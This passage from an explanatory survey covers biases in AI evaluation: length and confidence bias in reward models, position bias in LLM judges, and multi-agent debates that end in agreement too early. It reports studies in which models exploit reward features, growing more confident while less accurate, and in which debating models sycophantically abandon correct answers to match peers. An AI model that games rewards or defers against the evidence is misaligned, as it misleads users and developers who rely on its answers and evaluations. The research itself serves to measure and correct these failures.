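| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But at λ = 8, the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly while becoming slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a weaker guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed it.

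The evidence that training pressure moved to confidence is less direct. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored confident answers higher during these runs, so the drop in accuracy could have another cause. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52% and the experiment covers one model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

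Length and sycophancy may still be connected in other settings. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement if disagreement takes longer to explain.

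### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Whether a correction succeeds depends on the answers the starting model tends to write, which may differ from those in the test.

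Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes length from the sum. After training with a drift penalty of strength β, as in the objective from the first section,

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality in the starting model's answers) / β

Removing the reward for length lowers quality by 0.5/β if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, and raises it by the same amount if they tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5. The same rule applies to confidence, with its own correlation. The test scores are identical in both cases because the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same.

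In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied a correction published by Huang and colleagues to five reward models. The correction estimates how reward rises with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model used to pick the best of several answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics questions, AllenAI's model selected a correct answer 67.9% of the time with the correction, down from 71.5% without it.

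The correlation between length and reward across all answers can differ from the correlation among answers to the same prompt, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. If a reward model gives high scores to long, careful answers about programming and low scores to short, careless ones about trivia, length and reward will be correlated across all answers, even if the model doesn't prefer the longer of two answers to the same programming question.

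Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none that reported enough evidence to establish that its correction worked. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring the answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can only rule out a shift to exploiting the features it measures, so training could still exploit others.

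### How wordy models are, and whether judges reward it

Some current evidence on wordiness comes from YapBench, a test that Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply, and paired each with the shortest sufficient reply, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?" The prompts cover vague or nearly empty messages, simple factual questions and one-line coding tasks. For each model, the researchers counted how many characters each response ran beyond the shortest sufficient reply, took the median for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

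Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most concise, with 23 extra characters, and GLM-4.5 was the wordiest, with 1,427. GPT-5.2 had 87, Claude Opus 4.5 had 97, Gemini 3 Pro had 226 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 426. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have released successors. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones were slightly wordier, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21).

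YapBench does not show why models are wordy, because it does not compare the same model before and after preference training. OpenAI also used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, so preference training does not inevitably produce long answers. The length of answers seems to depend largely on what each developer rewards. Outside YapBench's simple prompts, extra text is not always waste, because a user may want an explanation.

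Judge models differ just as widely. In Soumik's 2026 test, some strongly favoured expanded answers and others did not. Fein and colleagues padded solutions by about the same factor as Soumik's expansions, and four of their five reward models scored the padded versions lower. The early finding that automatic evaluators favour length therefore no longer holds in general, and a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

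## Judges that change their verdict when two answers swap places

Position bias is easier to isolate than a preference for length, because swapping two answers leaves both texts unchanged. If a judge picks the same position in both orders, it has chosen each answer once, so neither wins. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues recommended comparing the answers in both orders to correct for the bias as well as to detect it. In recent experiments, some judges showed almost no position bias, while one changed its verdict on nine pairs out of ten. A judge with little bias on one task can also have a strong bias on another.

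### A thousand pairs of summaries

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, applied the swap test to three judges. They drew 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair summarizing the same article, from SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with summaries by 16 systems. The judge had to reply with a single letter: A if the first summary was better, B if the second was, or C for a tie. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so few of the changed verdicts are due to chance differences between runs.

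| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 (90.8%) | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 (32.9%) | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 (14.2%) | 68 | 38 | 36 |

The last column covers cases such as a judge declaring a tie in one order and choosing a summary in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 79.4% of the pairs, so most of its verdicts are not evidence of which summary is better.

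An unbiased judge can also change its verdict. If it sees no difference between two answers and picks at random, it will choose the same slot twice, and so change its verdict, on half of the pairs, but it will choose the first slot as often as the second. Bias appears as an imbalance between the slots, which is extreme for Claude Haiku 4.5 (794 to 1), strong for GPT-4o-mini (273 to 27) and mild for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (68 to 38).

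### Separating quality from position

Zhang and colleagues explain each verdict by two numbers. Let q be the amount by which answer A is better than answer B, and let p be the judge's position term, which is the same for every pair. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks A are

2 × (q + p) when A comes first

2 × (q − p) when A comes second

A positive p means the judge favours the first slot, and a negative p means it favours the second. If the answers are equally good, q is zero and the first one wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2p)). The estimated term for Claude Haiku 4.5 is −2.35, so the first of two equally good summaries would win only 0.9% of its decisive verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's term of −0.57 gives 24%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's term of −0.11 gives 45%. The range of plausible values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's term includes zero, so that model may have no position bias.

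Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick a summary in the first slot half the time only if q were 2.35. A judge without position bias would prefer that summary 99% of the time.

Testing a judge with the answers in only one order can't separate quality from position bias. Let q be A's advantage in quality over B and p the judge's bias towards the first answer, so that the log-odds of picking A are 2(q + p) when A comes first and 2(q − p) when A comes second. Suppose a judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first, which is a log-odds of 2. Then q + p = 1, but A could be much better than B, or the answers could be equally good and the judge biased. If the same judge picks A only 27% of the time when A comes second, a log-odds of −1, then q − p = −0.5. Solving the two equations gives q = 0.25 and p = 0.75, so A is slightly better, and an unbiased judge would pick it 62% of the time. Real judges return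 a verdict instead of a probability, so researchers have to estimate p from many pairs.

The formula also explains why order matters most when the answers are close in quality. Take GPT-4o-mini's term of −0.57, and treat its two verdicts on a pair as independent. With equal answers, it would choose the same slot twice on 63% of pairs. With a large quality difference, q = 2, it would do so on only 6%, although its bias is the same. Shi and colleagues argued in 2025 that the quality gap has a significant effect on position bias and that the difference in length does not, according to Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*

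Multiple-choice exams are an extreme case of unequal answers, since one option is right and the others are wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on the American law school admission test changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' answers. Small models changed 25–30% of theirs but gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests they were guessing more than favoring a position. However, developers often need a judge to compare two nearly equal versions of a model, and a small position bias can then decide many verdicts.

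### The same judge on other tasks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with pairs of answers and human verdicts. Each answer appeared once in each slot, so an unbiased judge should pick the first slot half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models tended to be more biased, but GPT-5.4-mini, at 1.3 points, was less biased than GPT-5.4.

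Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in this test, but about 40 points from one in the BayesJudge counts. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The MT-Bench answers come from models as unequal as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so many pairs have an obvious winner. The studies also used different kinds of text and prompts, and BayesJudge didn't let the judge reason before giving its verdict. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

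Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in BayesJudge, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on one task could therefore make the same judge worse on another.

Long answers seem especially difficult for judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, did so on 46.0% and 55.6% of pairs in two datasets.

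These figures are not directly comparable with those of Norman and colleagues, whose measure lets opposite errors cancel. A judge that picked whichever answer came first on half of the pairs, and whichever came second on the rest, would score zero even though the order decided every verdict. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the problem either, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict each time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the largest bias, almost always gave the same verdict when they saw the same pair again in the same order.

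### What to do with a split verdict

The swap test doubles the number of judgments a developer has to pay for. The usual rule declares an answer the winner only if it wins in both orders, and counts a split verdict as a tie. This removes many wrong verdicts, but also some correct ones.

Suppose 100 pairs each have a clear winner, and a judge picks the winner in 90 pairs when the answers appear in one order, in 80 when they are swapped, and in 75 both times. Judging each pair once in a random order would give, on average, 85 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. If a verdict counts only when it is the same in both orders, the judge is right on 75 pairs, wrong on 5 and undecided on 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

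Soumik found that swapping the answers and counting split verdicts as ties raised Gemini Flash's agreement with the reference verdicts by 4.7 percentage points, while the gains for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were not statistically significant. On adversarial pairs with a clear right answer, the rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Combining swapping with a stronger prompt produced fewer ties and raised Claude's accuracy by 11.5 points.

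*WARP* (2026) used five judges to evaluate generated answers about public opinion, and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended in ties. The paper treats a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias. But Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of only 0.8 points for the same model on MT-Bench, so many of the ties may reflect answers of similar quality.

When swapping the answers did not change the judges' choice of winner in WARP, the judges agreed with one another 85–100% of the time. This figure excludes the pairs on which the swap changed a judge's verdict, which are likely to be the hardest, so it overstates how often the judges would agree on the full set.

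### Position bias when there is only one answer

Position bias may also occur when a judge scores a single answer, because the prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of this list matters, using six open-weight judges and four datasets. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

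On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of these criteria also had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

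Such shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt in two ways, by average score over the ten orders and by average score over ten repetitions of the standard order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, since the top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. Some may be broken ties. At temperature 0, a judge tends to give the same whole-number score each time a prompt is repeated, so candidates can easily tie, and averaging over different orders can separate them.

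Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the judges with a strong bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so the benefit came from varying the order rather than from repetition.

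### Estimating the bias without swapping every pair

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, propose a correction for rankings of models that does not require every comparison in both orders. For each judge, they give every competing model a quality score s and the judge itself a position term b. The log-odds that the first answer wins are

s(first model) − s(second model) + b

This is the same idea as in BayesJudge, except that the quality scores belong to models instead of individual answers, and b corresponds to 2p.

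A loop of comparisons can reveal b even if the judge never sees a pair twice. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y with X first, Y and Z with Y first, and Z and X with Z first. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving 3b. If the log-odds are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, they add up to 1.2, so b is 0.4, and the first of two equal answers would win 60% of the time.

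Removing the position term is also more accurate than averaging the two orders. Suppose that one model's score is 1 higher than another's, and the judge has a strong position term of 3. The better model wins 98% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which still puts the better model ahead but makes the two look almost equal. Without the position term, the better model would win 73%.

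Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of answers that people had also compared, showing each pair in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept all the judgments made in one order but only 5% of those made in the other. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL's predictions remained stable. DIAL's predictions also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content.

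The method assumes that a judge has the same position term for every pair. The contradictory results for GPT-4o-mini make this doubtful across tasks. Cai and colleagues simulated what happens when the term varies between pairs. At the highest variation, the correlation between DIAL's ranking and the true human ranking fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. The method also leaves out ties, although a judge may declare ties more often in one order than the other.

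Even an unbiased judge can have different preferences from people, so DIAL's second step uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking.

### Where the bias comes from

Later experiments on other tasks give some support to both causes Zheng and colleagues suspected, training data and left-to-right processing. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of network to recall lists. A network that processes text strictly in order recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5, which can read a list in both directions, was about equally likely to start from any item. This result concerns memory, and it explains a preference for the beginning, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the end.

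The evidence on training data comes from retrievers, which search documents for relevant passages. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that the position of the relevant text in the training examples determined the direction of the bias. One model scored 0.778 on finding evidence at the beginning of a document when its training examples also had the evidence at the beginning, but 0.475 when they had it at the end. The result reversed when the test evidence was at the end. Training on evidence from all positions weakened the bias.

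At least one base model has a noticeable order effect, which suggests that preference training is not the only source of position bias in judges. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested base models by having them choose between two options in both orders. Accuracy differed between the orders by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but by 8.6 points for Qwen3-14B. The study did not run the same test on the instruct versions. Similar accuracy in both orders also does not mean that the individual verdicts stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

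Two studies measured biases related to position bias in models before and after tuning, and their results differ. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that tuned models were more prone to several errors known from human psychology, such as letting an irrelevant third option influence a choice. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) used survey questions and found that Llama 2 chat models reacted less than the base models to changes in wording that bias people, but more to other changes.

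Ordinary preference training also has no obvious way to teach a model to favour one position. The reward model scores each answer separately, without information about which one the rater saw first. If raters tend to pick the first answer and the order is random, their habit adds noise to the scores without favouring either position. Fein and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise less directly, if a reward model passes its sensitivity to the order of options on to the model it trains, but they did not test this.

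Training a model to compare answers can create position bias or reduce it. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model that scored pairs of texts favoured the second one after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then moved its choices towards an even split. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the score of RRM-7B, another model trained to compare answers, fell from 75.8 to 29.6 on one test when the order changed. The paper's own judge, which was trained on answers in random order, remained stable, though the two models also differ in other ways.

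None of these experiments shows that preference training causes position bias in judges. Researchers could test this directly by giving the base and instruct versions of one model the same pairs of answers in both orders, with a prompt that both can follow, and comparing their position terms.

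## Debates that end in agreement too early

Models in a debate can settle a disagreement themselves instead of leaving it to a judge. This helps only if they don't abandon the right answer during the discussion. In experiments from 2025 and 2026 they often did, particularly when only two models debated or when all the debaters were copies of one small model. Several of the researchers blame sycophancy, using the term broadly to include deference to other models. Their evidence that peers' answers can do harm is stronger than their evidence about the cause.

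### Counting collapsed debates

Yao, Shang and colleagues (*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, 2025) staged debates among groups of two or three debaters, using copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3-70B, or a mixture of the two. Both are open-weight instruct models. The debaters answered a multiple-choice question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject exam, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Each group also debated under a judge, another copy of Qwen3-32B that had to pick one debater's answer.

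At any point, such a debate is in one of four states:

| | At least one debater is right | No debater is right |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
| Answers differ | Positive disagreement | Negative disagreement |

A debate that starts in positive disagreement contains the right answer and gives the debaters something to resolve. Yao and colleagues call it a disagreement collapse if such a debate does not end in positive agreement. The disagreement collapse rate is

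debates that start in positive disagreement and do not end in positive agreement / all debates that start in positive disagreement

Suppose two debaters answer 100 questions. At first, both are right on 75, both are wrong on 9, and exactly one is right on the other 16. Of the debates on those 16 questions, 6 end with both debaters right, 5 with both giving the same wrong answer, 1 with two different wrong answers, and 4 with one debater still right and the other still wrong. The collapse rate is 62.5%, because 10 of the 16 debates did not end with both debaters right, but both ended up wrong in only 6 of those 10.

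Lasting disagreement counts as collapse, so two debaters who never changed an answer would score 100%, even though neither deferred to the other. If they always agreed in the end, and chance decided whose answer they settled on, they would score about 50%.

### Two debaters and three

Two-model debates gained almost nothing over a single model, while three-model debates on MMLU-Pro gained several points. The table gives the results without a judge, in percent. For mixed groups, the single-model baseline is the better of the two models.

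| Debaters | MMLU-Pro, single model | MMLU-Pro, debate | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA, single model | CommonsenseQA, debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 66.46 | 66.60 | 62.67 | 85.50 | 83.62 | 81.71 |
| Two Llamas | 62.90 | 62.00 | 62.14 | 85.01 | 83.70 | 86.36 |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.46 | 65.80 | 55.31 | 85.50 | 81.00 | 80.41 |
| Three Qwens | 66.46 | 72.10 | 31.66 | 85.50 | 85.59 | 43.36 |
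| Three Llamas | 62.90 | 65.20 | 36.62 | 85.01 | 84.52 | 49.35 |
| Two Qwens, one Llama | 66.46 | 73.00 | 27.46 | 85.50 | 85.91 | 43.32 |
| One Qwen, two Llamas | 66.46 | 70.40 | 33.33 | 85.50 | 84.93 | 51.57 |

Two Llamas had the highest collapse rate, 86.36% on CommonsenseQA, but scored only 1.3 points lower than a single Llama, a loss of about 16 questions out of roughly 1,200. The loss is small because most debates do not start in positive disagreement. On MMLU-Pro, debates collapsed on only about 10% of all questions for either pair of identical models.

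The best result without a judge came from two Qwens and a Llama, which scored 73.00% on MMLU-Pro against 66.46% for Qwen alone. The discussion may have contributed little to this gain, because a majority vote on the three models' first answers can already beat a single model, and Yao and colleagues did not compare the debates with such a vote. Pairs may have done worse partly because two debaters who disagree have no majority to break the tie.

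Adding a judge raised accuracy in all fourteen comparisons. For two Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 83.62% to 86.65% and the collapse rate fell from 81.71% to 41.27%. Part of that fall follows from the definition of collapse, because a judge has to choose and a disagreement can no longer last to the end. A judge that chose at random between one right and one wrong answer would have a collapse rate of 50%. In two-model debates, the collapse rate with a judge was between 36% and 46%, only a little better than chance.

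With three debaters, the collapse rate was higher under a judge in five of eight comparisons, although accuracy improved in all of them. These results are hard to reconcile if both rates cover the same debates. Yao and colleagues describe the judge's collapse rate as how often the judge sides with a wrong answer when the debaters disagree. If they mean disagreement at the end of the debate, the judge faced only the disputes the debaters failed to resolve, which are probably the hardest.

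### Is sycophancy the cause?

Yao and colleagues' main evidence for sycophancy is a correlation between how much debaters echoed one another and how often they abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement. They had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each debater from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for a pure echo of the others. Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, the correlation was 0.902.

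The two measures partly overlap. GPT-5-mini was prompted to look for signs that a debater "changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning". A debater that often switches to a peer's answer shows more of these signs, whether it is being agreeable or finds the peer's argument convincing. The debaters also had to keep their explanations under 100 words, so an honest change of mind could look like copying. The high correlation shows that debaters who lose correct answers tend to end up repeating their peers, but it does not establish why.

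In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues varied agreeableness directly with eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who puts accuracy first even if it means disagreeing to a "peacemaker" whose primary goal is to please the other debaters. They tested pairs of debaters with every combination of prompts. Two Qwen models scored lowest on CommonsenseQA, at 81.98%, when both were peacemakers, which confirms that excessive agreeableness can harm a debate. But the pair scored only 83.62% without any of these prompts, so explicitly telling them to please at the expense of accuracy lowered their score by less than 2 points. Either the unprompted models were already quite agreeable, or agreeableness accounts for only a small part of the errors.

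The best combinations often mixed the two kinds of persona, and Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures because a cooperative debater can still adopt a correct answer from another debater. The evidence for mixing is weaker than the evidence against making every debater agreeable. When Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, the best result came from two troublemakers. If the researchers chose the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions they used to measure it, it will also look good partly by luck. For two Qwens, the winning combination beat the unprompted pair by 0.25 points, or about three questions. Changing the judge's persona made little difference.

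Hiding which model gave each answer would test deference more directly, and *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) proposes this kind of anonymisation. A model that yields to an answer because it comes from a peer should behave differently once it cannot tell the peer's answer from its own, but anonymisation should not affect a model that yields to a good argument.

### Debate against a simple vote

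In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three debaters from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the majority vote on the first answers with the majority vote after two rounds of debate. Each result is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. On MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, it lowered accuracy in seven groups. The group of one Llama and two Mistrals lost the most, falling from 40.0% to 28.0%. On grade-school word problems, debate raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, but the consistent losses on CommonsenseQA are unlikely to be due to chance. On its everyday questions, models were apparently persuaded by wrong answers more often than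 by right ones. Under the martingale model from *Debate or Vote*, debate would instead leave accuracy unchanged on average.

Debaters were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other debater shared it. This may reflect social pressure or the difficulty of the question. A question that both peers get wrong is probably hard, so the model may already have been less sure of its answer. Experiments with scripted peers can separate these explanations because the researchers decide what the peers say.

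Wynn and colleagues also tried to counter sycophancy by telling the debating models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total payoff. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers the models abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. The prompt may have been too weak, so its failure does not rule out sycophancy. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the failures, since the results also varied with the model and the task.

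### Debate against a second attempt

Debate lets a model both reconsider its answer and read its peers' answers, so comparing debate with a vote on first answers can't separate the two effects. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small instruct model under three conditions to separate them. In each condition, the copies gave an initial answer and revised it over two rounds before a vote. In the debate, each copy saw its previous answer and those of its nine peers. In self-correction, it saw only its own. In the third condition, it saw peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without offering an answer to adopt.

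The tests were GSM-Hard, which consists of word problems with unusually large numbers, and a selection of difficult university-level MMLU questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | One copy, first answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
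| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled after debate, but it rose slightly more when the copies corrected their own answers without seeing one another's work. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant, and it used less than half as many tokens. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, unrelated reasoning gave a better result than relevant reasoning, so the length of the prompt cannot explain why debate did worse.

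Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three ways communication can do harm. In the first, which they call sycophantic conformity, copies of a model adopt the most common answer among their peers. Qwen's copies did this 85.5% of the time on the hard MMLU questions. After debate, 90.1% of them agreed with their team's most common answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but accuracy was 6 points lower after debate.

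The word "sycophantic" again implies more than was measured. A copy that treats its peers' answers as evidence would also tend to follow the majority, and following it can help. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies changed 18.8% of their wrong answers to correct ones after seeing their peers' answers, and changed only 6.9% of their correct answers to wrong ones. But ten copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among nine of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent peers.

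The second way is contextual fragility, in which reading other solutions disrupts a copy's reasoning without leading it to the majority's answer. Ministral lost 70.0% of its correct answers this way on GSM-Hard, and its copies agreed with one another less after debating. Most of this loss may come from the experiment's limit on answer length, because Ministral wrote longer replies after reading its peers' solutions and often reached the limit before giving a final answer. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of its answers to the hard MMLU questions were unusable, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 for those questions but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard. When Ministral's GSM-Hard result is excluded, debate scores 2 to 6 points lower than self-correction.

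In the third, consensus collapse, at least one copy has the right answer but the team votes for a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure this with the oracle gap, the share of questions that at least one copy gets right minus the share that the team gets right. For Llama on the hard MMLU questions, the shares were 69.3% and 45.0%, a gap of 24.3 points.

However, a large gap can arise by chance. If ten copies picked independently and at random among four options, at least one would be right on 94% of questions. The gap is also not always larger after a debate. On GSM-Hard, it was 5.7 points for Qwen after debate and 9.3 after self-correction, and the pattern was the same for Llama. A better sign of harm is that the whole team lost right answers, which no voting rule can then recover. At least one Qwen copy was right on 64.5% of GSM-Hard questions after debate, compared with 70.3% after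 self-correction.

### Copying, swapping and standing still

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) had pairs of models debate until they agreed or five rounds had passed. They counted an interaction as sycophantic if a debater copied its peer's answer without giving its own reasoning, or if the two swapped answers, which can delay or prevent agreement. When GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini, 21% to 42% of interactions were sycophantic, depending on the dataset. In most of these cases, the pair quickly agreed on a wrong answer and gave closely matching explanations.

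In 10–15% of the cases, the debaters swapped answers. For example, if one debater answers "mother" and the other "grandmother", and each defers to the other, they still disagree. Yao and colleagues classify such a debate as still in positive disagreement and count it as collapsed, as they would if both debaters had kept their original answers. The collapse rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair defers too much or not at all.

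Pitre and colleagues' remedy detects stalled debates, swapped answers and near-identical explanations, and then rewrites the question. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples with known answers, writes a longer prompt with guiding steps and less irrelevant detail. Across six datasets, this method matched or beat every other debate method they tried. In a version with three different models, it scored 80% on a set of constraint problems, against 66% for the best competing method. It also reduced copying and answer swapping.

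A clearer question would help even a model working alone, so the improvement is not good evidence that sycophancy caused the errors. Removing the rewriting step lowered accuracy the most on four of the six datasets. Pitre and colleagues read failed debates and attributed half of the failures to misunderstood questions, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to differences in formatting. Some apparent disagreements may have come from two reasonable readings of the same question.

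Much newer models can express a lot of agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had committees drawn from three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. At each turn, a debater received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction and reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

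Depending on the committee, debaters reported strong agreement with their peer in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet 92.2–96.6% of their answers to the survey question were the same at the end of a debate as at the start. When Qian secretly told one debater to oppose its peer's central conclusion, the peer changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

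Debaters that reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back changed their answers in 55% to 100% of cases, though each kind of committee had at most 20 such cases. Qian suggests that these concessions are rare because the debaters share the same prompt and have very similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools.

These questions have no right answer, so the study cannot show whether the models should have changed their positions, and models may change position more readily on factual questions. The study does show that the tone of a debate is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its position. It also makes the collapse rate harder to interpret, because a pair of models that held their answers this firmly on factual questions would have a very high rate without any sycophancy.

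### A debate that corrected more than it spoiled

The clearest evidence in favour of debate comes from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which tested Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes how several variables influence one another, gives some probabilities, and asks whether one variable affects another. Answering it takes both causal reasoning and arithmetic.

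One model, chosen at random, answers first. The second reads that answer, looks for flaws and gives its own answer. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, the first model can defend or revise its answer, and if they still disagree, the second gives the final response.

When Qwen spoke first, accuracy rose from 84.16% for its initial answers to 89.41% after debate. When DeepSeek spoke first, it rose from 78.03% to 87.45%. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. When the models initially disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled, and only 148 of the 10,112 debates ended without agreement.

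DeepSeek accepted Qwen's answers more readily than Qwen accepted DeepSeek's, so some of the improvement came from the weaker model deferring to the stronger. Deference cannot explain all of it, because debates that DeepSeek began ended with higher accuracy than Qwen's first answers, and Qwen also improved by debating a weaker model.

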